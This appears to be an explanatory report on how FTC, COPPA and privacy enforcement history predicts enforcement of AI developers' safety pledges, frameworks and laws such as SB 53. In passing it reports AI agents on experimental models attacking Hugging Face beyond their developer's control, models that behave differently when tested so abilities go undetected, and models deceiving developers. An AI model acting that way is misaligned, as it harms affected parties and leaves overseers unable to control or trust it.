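# What consumer protection enforcement history predicts about enforcing AI safety commitments

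## What are AI safety commitments, and who can enforce them?

An AI safety commitment is any duty or public promise by an AI developer to limit the risks of its models. Those risks range from a chatbot harming a child who uses it to a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary promises to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls these the first major commitments by top AI companies to a government. Since then, developers have published their own safety rules, and lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written some of the same practices into law.

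Courts have tested few of these obligations, but regulators have spent more than 25 years enforcing similar duties in children's privacy, data protection and advertising. That record helps predict how the new obligations will be enforced only to the extent that they resemble the old ones.

### Four kinds of obligation

The loosest obligations are pledges to governments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI), which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and that President Trump called it "morally binding". It had no dates at first, but in December the six companies agreed to some, including 31 December 2026 for hiring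 an external auditor. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary.

Developers also make public commitments through safety frameworks, documents in which they explain how they will test for severe risks and what they will do when a model reaches set danger levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, sets capability thresholds in areas such as cybersecurity and ties safeguards to them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a document in 2025. Developers write these frameworks themselves and can change them unless a statute prevents it.

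Frontier AI statutes regulate developers of the most capable models, which legislators usually define by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins called it the first of its kind in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and report serious incidents to the state, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Publishing a framework was already an industry custom, and the law made it a duty, though each company still chooses most of the content.

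Consumer-facing duties protect the person using the product, and most of them were written before AI products existed. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before a service collects data from children under 13. A company that knowingly collects such data through a chatbot without that consent breaks the law, just as the maker of a game or video app would. Legislators have begun to add duties specific to AI. An EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, took effect on 2 December 2026, following the timetable described in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026).

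The same act can fall under several of these. Suppose a developer promises the White House that outside experts will test its models, repeats the promise on its website, writes it into its safety framework and then skips the tests. It has broken a pledge that nobody can sue on directly, but it may also have violated SB 53 and misled its customers. An authority can pursue whichever claim is easiest to prove, so a weak pledge can sometimes have more legal effect than its terms suggest.

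### The authorities that could act

In the United States, most enforcement of AI safety commitments falls to authorities that long predate AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal consumer protection agency. It can compel documents and written answers, bring a case over an unfair or deceptive practice, bind a company with an order, and ask a federal court for civil penalties if the company breaks that order (FTC, 2025). Many of its cases end in a consent order, a settlement that sets rules for the company's conduct, often for 20 years.

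The FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House task force on AI, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. That task force agreed on the December dates with the six companies. The official best placed to treat a broken accord promise as deception therefore helps run the body that secured it. This could make an FTC case more likely, because the chairman knows what the companies agreed to. It could equally make one less likely, if the White House prefers to deal with failures in private.

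The Department of Justice takes companies to court on the federal government's behalf, including under the FTC Act and COPPA. When it reorganised this work, the Department of Justice (2025) put consumer cases in one section and created a second section to sue states and others that obstruct federal policies. Its examples concerned immigration and medicine, not AI, but the mandate looks wide enough to cover a state AI law that the White House dislikes. The department could therefore challenge a state's AI safety law while still enforcing federal consumer protection law.

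Each state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can sue under the state's consumer protection law for court orders and civil penalties. In *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, the law firm Kelley Drye described the states' powers over false statements as virtually identical to the FTC's. California has already used its powers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public, after AI agents running on its experimental models attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026. As the title shows, a state can ask a court to end a public nuisance, govern a company's future conduct, and order it to pay money. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53.

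In Europe, national data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. They can order a company to stop using personal data or fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Because their powers cover only personal data, they can police how a chatbot handles its users' conversations but can do little to enforce commitments about biological weapons.

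The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models directly, require fixes and, in serious cases, ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission says the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and expects these to continue and perhaps intensify now that the office has formal powers.

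### Why privacy and consumer protection are a fair comparison

None of the AI obligations above requires a regulator to approve a model before release. The developer releases it when it chooses, and an authority may or may not look into it afterwards. Privacy and advertising regulators have always worked in this position, and for much of the past 25 years they have faced technology companies whose products changed faster than the rules. In this respect they are a closer model than aviation or medicine, which also involve dangerous technology but where a regulator approves the product before anyone can sell it.

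A second similarity is that American privacy enforcement grew largely out of companies' own statements. Kelley Drye noted that the FTC had challenged such statements in hundreds of privacy cases. The FTC had also repeatedly pursued companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for moving Europeans' data to the United States. Those programmes were voluntary, as the AI pledges are. The firm concluded in 2023 that the FTC could enforce the White House pledges and probably would. It conceded that most of the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements, which weakens the precedent because a settlement binds only the company that signs it and leaves the legal theory untested.

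Information is also scarce. Wang and colleagues tried to find out whether 16 companies had kept the 2023 promises, which more companies had joined since the original seven signed. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave a point only if the company's own public documents showed that it met the indicator. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

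A zero in that study does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the company may guard its weights well and have sound security reasons for not saying how. Regulators also have trouble telling, since the White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did. The EU has tried to solve this problem by requiring companies to answer its questions, with fines for incomplete or misleading answers. Even so, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about what a model can do and how the provider trained it.

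Enforcement is harder for AI in one respect, because a developer may not know what its own model can do, whereas a company that misuses personal data generally knows, or could find out, what it collected. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities can go undetected before release. An authority could therefore obtain every document a developer holds and still not learn whether the model has such an ability.

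The privacy record is a better guide to which types of rules authorities choose to enforce than to how many AI cases they will bring. Privacy violations are common and often affect millions of people, whose complaints lead to cases. The catastrophic risks in SB 53 involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most breaches of a duty to guard against such an event will have no victim. There are also far fewer frontier developers than websites.

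### From a breach to a change in conduct

A rule on paper has to pass through five steps before it alters what a company does:

1. Someone notices the breach.
2. An authority opens a formal investigation.
3. The authority brings a case.
4. The company actually pays the penalty or obeys the order.
5. The company's conduct changes.

An obligation can fail at any of the five steps, and the losses compound. If 80% of breaches survived each step, only about a third would survive all five (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If half survived each step, about 3% would. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an authority with strong powers may achieve little if one step is weak.

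Noticing a broken commitment is hard. At many companies, the promise to protect model weights may have stalled at this stage because outsiders had nothing to inspect. In the Hugging Face case, according to the California Attorney General, OpenAI's own account is that it learned of its loss of control days later, from the victim.

The second step is difficult to observe from outside. The FTC generally keeps its investigations secret until it files a complaint, so a company with no public case against it may have been under investigation for two years or not at all. The AI Office's compliance dialogues are not formal investigations, but a developer might well improve its safeguards because of one, and a count of cases would miss that change. These dialogues may account for some of what looks like inaction in Europe, though outsiders can't tell how much.

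An investigation may never lead to a case, because the evidence is weak or the agency has other priorities. An appeal may reduce a sanction or delay it for years. The FTC cannot impose a civil penalty itself and has to persuade a federal court to do so. Headlines tend to give the announced sum, which can be more than the company pays.

Even a company that pays its fine in full may not change its behavior, since a rich company can treat the fine as a business expense. Measuring change also requires knowing roughly what the company would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues had this problem with the 2023 pledges, some of which described things the signatories were already doing. They recommended that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether the pledges had changed anything.

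An obligation is *enforced* once an authority has opened a formal case over a breach and obtained a penalty, an order or a binding settlement. This standard is lower than the fifth step so that outsiders can usually verify whether it has been met. An obligation is *symbolic* if companies meet it on paper, or ignore it, and no authority tests whether it changes what they do.

How easily an authority can enforce a commitment depends on what it has to prove. It can prove breach of a bright-line duty from simple facts, such as a missed deadline or an unpublished document. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. A judgement duty is harder to enforce because proving a breach requires expert assessment. SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework. If that framework promises safeguards adequate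 to the risk, a court would have to hear experts argue over what "adequate" means, and the developer will usually employ more of those experts than the state does.

In practice, the 15-day deadline is fixed, but deciding whether and when it has started takes judgement. It runs from the discovery of a critical incident, and a company can dispute when that discovery happened. One type of critical incident is a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a company that filed no report could argue that the risk had not materially increased.

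Bright-line duties also have a drawback, because a company can satisfy one without becoming any safer. The auditor promise in the White House accord has a date that anyone can check. But as Stan observed, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December, fully comply, and go years without an audit.

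## How does a broken promise become a legal violation?

When the FTC started to police websites in the late 1990s, it had no general privacy law to enforce, so it relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." Many websites had voluntarily published privacy policies, and the FTC's lawyers treated those policies as statements to customers that could be true or false, like advertising claims. A company could therefore break the law by breaking a promise that no law had required it to make. AI developers' pledges and safety frameworks are similar promises.

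### The tests for deception and unfairness

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress, and it still uses that test. A practice is deceptive if:

1. a company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead;
2. it would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
3. the point is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

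The FTC does not have to show that a claim actually deceived a customer. If reasonable people could understand a statement in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. It is not liable for outlandish misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark (the letter's example). When a company addresses a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim, so a claim aimed at doctors is deceptive only if it would mislead doctors. This could matter for safety frameworks, which have a fairly specialist readership.

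Materiality is often the easiest element to prove. The FTC presumes a claim is material if it is express or if it significantly concerns health or safety. The agency generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration or honest opinion. An opinion can still be deceptive if the company does not hold it, or if a reasonable listener would take it as a statement of fact.

A practice can be legally unfair even if the company made no promise. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act in 1994. In principle, it could apply to an AI developer that had published no safety framework and signed no pledge.

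In practice, unfairness is hard to use against catastrophic risk. The FTC does not act on "merely speculative" harms, although under a footnote in its 1980 statement, a significant risk of concrete harm can be enough. A chatbot that has already given dangerous advice to teenagers would meet that standard more easily than a model that might one day help someone make a pathogen. The FTC also noted in the statement that it had once refused to write a rule on aerosol propellants because bodies with more expertise were already studying their safety. It could give the same reason for not acting on biological weapons. By the FTC's own account, unfairness also became "the theory of last resort" in the 1990s, which is partly why the early privacy cases rested on deception.

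### GeoCities, Eli Lilly and Microsoft Passport

GeoCities, the subject of the FTC's first internet privacy case, hosted home pages for more than 2 million members. Its application form asked for optional details such as income, education and marital status. According to the FTC, the company told members that it would use their information only to send offers they had requested, and that it would not release the optional details without permission. It then passed the information to outside firms, which used it to target members with advertising. It also told children that it collected the details they gave to join a club, but third-party "community leaders" ran the club and kept the data.

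GeoCities agreed to settle in 1998, and the order became final in February 1999 (FTC, *In the Matter of GeoCities*, 1999). The company paid no fine, but it had to do much more than stop making false statements. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (1998) describes a 20-year order requiring GeoCities to post a prominent privacy notice, get a parent's consent before collecting data from children aged 12 and under, offer existing members the chance to have their data deleted, and train its staff. The FTC called the notice and consent rules "fencing-in" provisions, which reach beyond the original offence to prevent a repeat. The consent rule matched guidelines that the industry had written for itself, so GeoCities's false statement turned a voluntary standard into a legal duty for that company.

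Eli Lilly's promise was much less explicit. The drug company ran an email service reminding people to take their medication, including the antidepressant Prozac. In June 2001, an employee emailed all 669 subscribers to say that the service was closing, and put every address in the "To:" line, where all of them could see it. Lilly's privacy policy stated that the company "respects the privacy of visitors to its Web sites" and described security measures, such as encryption, that protected the confidentiality of their information, but Lilly had never said that such a disclosure could not happen.

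In its complaint, *In the Matter of Eli Lilly and Company* (2002), the FTC read these statements as an implied claim that Lilly took appropriate steps to protect its subscribers' data. It alleged that this claim was false because Lilly had not properly trained or supervised the employee, who had no experience writing such a program, and no experienced colleague had checked it. The FTC also alleged that Lilly had violated some of its own written policies. The settlement required Lilly to set up a security programme with named staff, a risk assessment and an annual written review. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that had alerted the FTC to the leak after hearing from a patient, complained that Lilly should have paid a fine and compensated the victims.

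Eli Lilly is probably the most useful precedent for enforcing a vaguely worded safety promise, but it is a fragile one. Lilly settled, so no court decided whether a statement about respecting privacy amounts to a claim about staff training. The FTC could also point to an embarrassing accident, and most breaches of an AI safety framework will not produce one.

Microsoft's sign-in service, Passport, let people use one name and password across many websites and store their credit card details. Microsoft told users that "powerful online security" protected their accounts. In 2002, with no known security breach, the FTC alleged that Microsoft had made four false claims: that its security was reasonable and appropriate, that buying through Passport was generally safer than buying from the same site without it, that Passport collected only the data described in its policy, and that the children's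 version gave parents control over what participating sites could collect. The agency's chairman said that "even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act".

*Microsoft Cuts Passport Deal With FTC* reported that the FTC had found only the potential for breaches, and that the settlement committed Microsoft to 20 years of independent audits. An outside professional had to certify the security programme every two years. Here too there was no fine at that stage, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

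Of the three cases, Passport is the closest to a frontier AI case, because the FTC challenged the adequacy of safeguards before anything had gone wrong. But the agency had an easier case than it would have with AI. Security specialists in 2002 had a fair idea of how a company should protect stored credit card numbers, while specialists today still disagree about what would adequately protect against a model that deceives its developer. The FTC could also prove some of the Passport claims false without expert argument, including one about whether Microsoft kept a record of each user's sign-ins.

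Advocacy groups prompted both of the 2002 cases. The ACLU petitioned the FTC about Lilly in July 2001, and a coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained about Passport the same month. Lilly settled about six months later and Microsoft after about thirteen. These quick settlements after outside complaints suggest that noticing the breach, the first step of enforcement, may depend as much on advocacy groups as on the authority.

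### Why a first breach normally carries no civil penalty

The FTC's limited legal power, rather than leniency, explains the absence of fines in these cases. As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *What Can You Buy for $51,744?*, the FTC normally cannot get a civil penalty for unfair or deceptive conduct alone, but it can if the company has broken a specific FTC rule or a consent order. Even critics who think the FTC is far too timid accept this limit, including EPIC in *What the FTC Could Be Doing (But Isn't) To Protect Privacy* (2021). After the breach at the credit bureau Equifax, a government watchdog similarly concluded that the FTC lacked a practical way to impose penalties in data security cases, as Fox Business reported in *Equifax breach highlights need for more robust FTC enforcement, government report says*.

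Once a consent order is final, any violation of it can bring a civil penalty. Under the FTC's procedures, the company signs the order without admitting that it broke the law, and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The maximum penalty was $11,000 per violation at the time of the three cases above. By 2025 it had reached $53,088, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

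The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Lilly could not have been fined for its original mistake, but if it had repeated the mistake under its order and a judge had counted each of the 669 exposed addresses as a separate violation, the maximum would have been about $7.4 million. At today's rate, a single violation that continued for a year would cost at most about $19 million, which is not much to a company that spends billions on computing. Penalties become serious when a violation affects many people. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 for breaking an earlier order, in a case that affected more than 140 million customers.

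The FTC has two ways to seek a penalty from a company that is not already under an order, but neither helps much with AI safety promises. First, it can enforce a specific rule or statute. The FTC (2021) told Congress that many of the other laws it enforces allow penalties for a first violation. COPPA is one of them, but no such federal rule covers safety frameworks. Second, it can show that a company knowingly did something the FTC had already ruled unlawful in a case against someone else. The FTC must have litigated that earlier case to a decision, so its many privacy settlements do not qualify.

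An AI developer that breaks a safety promise for the first time would therefore probably face an order and no federal penalty. The order could still be a heavy sanction, because twenty years of outside audits and mandatory record-keeping cost money and another false statement could bring a large penalty. But that penalty would come only in a second case, so it may do little to deter a company that doubts it will ever face one.

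### The Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield record

The closest precedents for the AI pledges are Safe Harbor, a voluntary data-transfer programme that began in 2000, and Privacy Shield, which replaced it in 2016. American companies could qualify to receive Europeans' personal data by certifying to the US Department of Commerce each year that they followed a list of privacy principles, such as giving people notice and keeping their data secure. They also had to declare publicly that they would comply, and the FTC could treat a false declaration as deception.

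The FTC's *Privacy Shield and Safe Harbor Enforcement* lists 65 cases up to 2023. The great majority involved companies that claimed to be certified when they were not. The list includes 39 Safe Harbor cases, the same number given in the Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges They Falsely Claimed Participation*.

| Main Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield charge | Safe Harbor | Privacy Shield | Total |
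|---|---|---|---|
| False or lapsed certification | 36 | 23 | 59 |
| Breach of the principles on handling data | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All cases | 39 | 26 | 65 |

The three Safe Harbor cases about the principles were against Google, Facebook and Myspace. For Privacy Shield, the FTC (2023) named Twitter, CafePress and the fertility app Flo. The two rows overlap somewhat, because some companies with a certification problem had also skipped a programme requirement. This was true of two of four companies that settled in December 2019 (InfoLawGroup, *FTC Continues to Enforce Privacy Policy Promises*, 2019). Moving all of these cases into the second row would narrow the gap, but certification cases would still outnumber the others.

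Many of the certification cases look rather trivial. The companies include a bagel maker, a motor racing school and several American football teams. The twelve companies in Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions* settled charges that they had falsely claimed their certifications were current. To prove such a case, the FTC only had to compare the company's website with the Department of Commerce's records. It did not need to know how the company treated personal data, so a company with excellent privacy practices could lose because somebody forgot to send in a form.

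The cases about the principles took much more investigation, because the FTC had to find out what had happened inside each company. Flo had allegedly shared users' health information with analytics firms after promising to keep it private, and CafePress had allegedly failed to secure customers' data and then covered up a major breach.

Enforcement also came in bursts. The first Safe Harbor cases date from 2009, nine years after the programme started. *Claiming Privacy Shield Participation on Your Website* counts 10 settlements from 2009 to 2013, then 14 in 2014 and 15 in 2015. Privacy Shield followed a similar course, with 3 cases in 2017, 5 in 2018, and a jump in 2019 that brought the total to 21 by December. The law firm WilmerHale, in *FTC Steps Up Privacy Shield Enforcement Actions* (2019), linked the increase to pressure from the European Commission, which could have withdrawn its approval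 of the programme. The Commission had asked in particular for more enforcement of the substantive requirements, but most of the additional cases were not about those requirements.

In its letter, the FTC (2023) promised to concentrate in future on substantive violations under a third programme, the Data Privacy Framework. A year later, the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)451* (2024) recorded no FTC decisions under that programme, though several certified companies were under investigation. That was early, and investigations are slow, but the lack of decisions fits the earlier pattern, in which officials found it easier to promise substantive enforcement than to deliver it.

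The FTC's case against Miniclip shows how long even a simple false claim can last. In 2009 the Swiss game maker joined a children's privacy programme run by an industry body, the Children's Advertising Review Unit. Companies that follow the rules of such a programme count as complying with COPPA. The unit ended Miniclip's membership in 2015, but the FTC alleged that the company kept claiming to be a member until mid-2019. The FTC also alleged that Miniclip's privacy policy on Facebook said its practices "have been reviewed and meet the standards" of the programme. In 2020 Miniclip agreed to an order that banned it from misrepresenting its membership of any privacy or security programme and required it to keep compliance records.

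The industry body knew in 2015 that Miniclip was no longer a member, but the company's public website kept claiming membership for about four years. The FTC charged Miniclip only over that claim and did not address whether it had mistreated any child's data. One commissioner thought the case showed a wider weakness and called for an overhaul of the self-regulatory programmes, as the IAPP reported in *Oversight, transparency of COPPA safe harbors debated*.

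An AI company could easily repeat Miniclip's mistake by saying that an outside body had audited its models when none had, or by still advertising its membership of a safety scheme after leaving it. The Safe Harbor record suggests that the FTC would be far more likely to act on a false claim like that than on a complaint that the company's safeguards were too weak.

### Testing a sentence from a safety framework

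In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stated that a model reaching "High" capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. Suppose OpenAI released such a model even though its staff had concluded that the safeguards were too weak.

The sentence looks like a factual claim. Although it is worded as an internal rule, a reader would reasonably infer that any High-level model on sale has the safeguards, just as the FTC inferred from Lilly's policy that the company took appropriate care. It is also much more specific than a statement about respecting privacy.

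It is less clear that the sentence addresses consumers. Few chatbot users will open the framework, and the FTC would have a better case if OpenAI had repeated the claim in a product announcement or on a page for customers. But in January 2024 the agency warned companies that sell access to their AI models to keep their privacy commitments wherever they made them, including in promotional material, according to Crowell & Moring's *Need A Reminder About AI Privacy Compliance?* (2024). The same reasoning should cover safety commitments, though the warning did not mention them.

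The FTC starts with an advantage on materiality, because it presumes that express claims and safety claims matter to consumers. OpenAI could reply that the severe harms in its framework would mostly fall on people other than its customers, and that someone choosing a chatbot to help with work emails gives those harms little thought. A bank or hospital buying access for thousands of employees might well consider them.

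If the FTC had only its own opinion of the safeguards, breach would be the hardest part to prove, because the word "sufficiently" makes compliance a matter of judgement. Breach is easier to prove in the example because OpenAI's own staff thought the safeguards were inadequate, and the FTC can demand the documents in which they said so. A record showing that the company had skipped its own review would be even stronger evidence, because no expert would have to interpret it.

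The same framework also says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This hedged sentence promises almost nothing, so OpenAI could hardly make it false by lowering a requirement. It also weakens the firmer sentence, because anyone who reads both knows that the standard can change. The FTC would not always have to accept this as a defence, since its 1983 letter warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline. OpenAI also promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly. If it lowered a requirement without doing so, the FTC could prove the breach from the missing announcement, without having to show that the new safeguards were inadequate.

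### Could the FTC have enforced the 2023 White House pledges?

The law firm Kelley Drye argued that breaking the AI safety promises could be a legal violation, and it first pointed to how public the promises were. Senior people from each company affirmed them at the White House, and some of the companies repeated them on their own websites with details of how they would apply them. The firm conceded that many of the pledges were vague or concerned the future, but it thought some were actionable immediately. Its examples were the promises to test models internally and externally for a list of risks and to report the models' capabilities and limits publicly. If a company released a model with no external testing, the FTC could compare that fact with the promise without having to judge the quality of any test.

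The argument looks sound for those two promises, but much weaker for pledges that use words like "developing" and "prioritizing". A company that promised to prioritise research into the risks of AI, and then spent very little on it, could say it had given the work as much priority as it could afford. The Lilly case suggests that soft language is not a complete defence, but Lilly had also said it already had security measures in place. To show that an aspiration was deceptive, the FTC would probably need evidence that the company never meant it.

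Customers may not rely on these documents, but the FTC does not have to prove that anyone did, only that the claim was likely to affect their choices. Few of Lilly's subscribers can have studied its privacy policy closely either. But a privacy policy describes what will happen to the reader's own data, while pledges about biological weapons or the theft of model weights mostly concern risks to other people, so it is harder to show that they would affect a purchase. This is much easier to show for promises about child safety or protecting users from hackers.

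The FTC's willingness to bring such a case may also depend on the White House. Since Kelley Drye made its prediction in 2023, the Supreme Court has ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without cause, as the consumer coalition TACD (2026) pointed out in a letter to the European Commission. The FTC may therefore be slow to sue a company that the White House regards as a partner, and quicker to sue one that the White House dislikes.

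The most serious difficulty is that companies can change their promises. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development of more powerful models, or delay their release, if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The decision angered critics, and *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the statement's organisers cited it in November. But Section 5 treats openly withdrawing a promise differently from breaking it. If Anthropic was keeping the commitment when it withdrew it, and told the public about the change, the FTC had no false statement to challenge. A customer who had chosen Anthropic because of the pledge might feel cheated, but could switch to another company.

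SB 53 has its own ban on false statements, but under Section 5 a company's freedom to revise a promise depends largely on whether it announces the change before making it. A developer that announces a weaker policy and then follows it is probably safe, but one that weakens its practice first and leaves the old promise on its website is in the same position as Miniclip.

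## How often has American children's privacy law been enforced?

The FTC can seek a civil penalty for a company's first breach of COPPA, so the law lacks the main weakness of Section 5. It applies whether or not the company has promised anything, and both parties in Congress support its aims. If American authorities enforced any technology law often, it would probably be this one, so its record gives a reasonable upper estimate of how often most AI safety laws will be enforced.

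Congress passed the Act in 1998 after the FTC surveyed 212 websites that seemed aimed at children and young teenagers. *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023) reports that 89% of them collected personal information from children. Some asked about parents' incomes and Social Security numbers.

### Who has to comply, and how children get around it

The FTC's rule under the Act took effect in April 2000. A company that falls under it must:

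- tell parents what information it collects and how it uses it;
- get a parent's "verifiable" consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's information;
- let parents see and delete the information, and refuse further collection;
- ask for no more information than a child needs to give to take part in an activity; and
- take reasonable steps to keep the information secure.

The rule also now limits how long a company can keep the information. Consent is verifiable if the method is reasonably likely, given the available technology, to reach the actual parent. For example, a company can charge the parent's credit card or have the parent call trained staff. The FTC also allowed a cheaper method, an email with a follow-up message, for companies that kept the information to themselves. It planned to withdraw this option in 2002, when it expected better technology to be available. That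 technology still didn't exist in 2006, so the FTC kept the option indefinitely.

Two tests decide whether a company has these duties. The first is whether its service is "directed to children". The FTC looks at the service as a whole, including its subject matter, advertising, use of cartoon characters and any evidence about who uses it. A company whose service is directed to children has to comply for its young users whether or not it knows their ages.

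Every other service has to comply only if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child under 13. According to the FTC's *Implementing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act* (2007), a website gets this knowledge if a child gives an age or school grade when registering, or if a concerned parent contacts it. A general website that never asks about age can therefore have many young users without owing them any duties under the law. If it does ask and a child answers honestly, it has to get a parent's consent or turn the child away.

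Turning children away is much cheaper, so many services ask for a date of birth and block anyone under 13. A ten-year-old who enters a false birth year gets in, and the company still has no actual knowledge that the user is a child. The FTC saw this problem early and advised websites not to announce the age limit beside the question, and to use a cookie to stop children from going back to enter another date. It conceded that no such method was foolproof.

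The social network Xanga asked users for their dates of birth but let in those whose answers showed that they were under 13, and in 2006 it paid a $1 million penalty. The penalty depended on the evidence Xanga had collected, so a competitor whose young users lied about their ages would have avoided one.

The FTC has since tried to make better age checks less risky for companies. Checking a user's age can involve collecting a child's data. In February 2026, the agency said it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience or mixed-audience services over data they collect only to check age, if they protect the data and then delete it (Loeb & Loeb, *Children's Online Privacy in 2026*, 2026).

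The same incentive could arise in AI safety, because a developer that monitors its models less closely will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report under SB 53.

### Cases, investigations and staff

The FTC started in 2000 by browsing children's websites and sending warnings to those with problems. In April 2001, a year after the rule took effect, it announced its first three civil penalty cases. By February 2007 it had brought 12 cases. In October 2018, twenty years after Congress passed the Act, the FTC reported a total of 28 cases and just over $10 million in penalties, or about 1.5 cases a year since the rule took effect and roughly $360,000 per case.

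The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Report to Congress on COPPA Staffing, Enforcement and Remedies* has the best figures on what happens before the agency brings a case. Between May 2017 and May 2022, the FTC had 80 formal investigations open into possible COPPA violations, announced 11 cases, and sent warning letters to three other companies. Ten of the 11 cases alleged a breach of the rule itself, and the other, the Miniclip case, was about a false claim of membership.

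| Period | Cases alleging a breach of COPPA | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 to February 2007 | 12 | 1.8 |
| February 2007 to October 2018 | 16 | 1.4 |
| October 2018 to May 2022 | 8 | 2.3 |
| May 2022 to December 2026 | at least 10 | 2.2 |
| Whole period | at least 46 | 1.7 |

The cases in the last period were against Epic Games, the education platform Edmodo, Amazon, Microsoft, the messaging app NGL, TikTok, Cognosphere (the company behind the game Genshin Impact), Disney, the toy maker Apitor, and Iconic Hearts, which runs the messaging app Sendit. At the end of May 2026, the most recent COPPA cases on the FTC's list of children's privacy matters were the three from September 2025, against Disney, Apitor and Iconic Hearts.

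The 80 investigations had produced 11 cases, or about 14%, when the FTC reported. The final share will be higher, because many of the investigations were still open. Epic Games, for example, settled seven months later, so the FTC must already have been investigating it. If all four cases that the FTC announced in the year or so after the report came from the same 80, the share would rise to 19%. The share of all suspected breaches that lead to a case is lower, because the FTC counts an investigation as formal only once its staff decide to seek a legally binding demand for information, and many suspected breaches never reach that stage.

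The FTC estimated that COPPA took up the equivalent of only 9 to 11 full-time employees, and no unit worked on it exclusively. That is four to five years of staff time per announced case, although the same people also revised the rule, advised companies and answered a public hotline. With this staff, an agency with a clear statute and strong public support could manage only about two cases a year. AI safety cases are likely to need more staff time each, because the evidence is more technical.

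State attorneys general can also enforce COPPA, but they were slow to start. The law requires them to notify the FTC of any case they bring, and by 2007 none had done so.

### Larger companies and larger penalties

The early defendants were mostly small websites or consumer brands, including Hershey, Mrs. Fields and a popcorn company that paid $10,000. In the first 11 penalty cases, the FTC obtained about $1.8 million, more than half of it from Xanga.

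YouTube's settlement in 2019 was much larger. YouTube and its parent company, Google, agreed to pay $170 million, of which New York received $34 million. The FTC and New York's attorney general alleged that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels to target ads at them, without asking their parents. YouTube presented itself as a general-audience service, and other people had made the videos, but it had promoted itself to toy makers as a place to reach children. That made it hard to deny knowing that some of its channels were for children.

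| Company | Year | Penalty | Main COPPA allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube and Google | 2019 | $170 million | Tracked viewers of children's channels without parental consent |
| Epic Games (Fortnite) | 2022 | $275 million | Collected children's data without parental consent |
| Amazon (Alexa) | 2023 | $25 million | Kept children's voice recordings indefinitely |
| Microsoft (Xbox) | 2023 | $20 million | Collected children's data before asking parents, and kept it too long |
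| Cognosphere (Genshin Impact) | 2025 | $20 million | Collected children's data without parental consent |
| Disney | 2025 | $10 million | Failed to label children's videos on YouTube |

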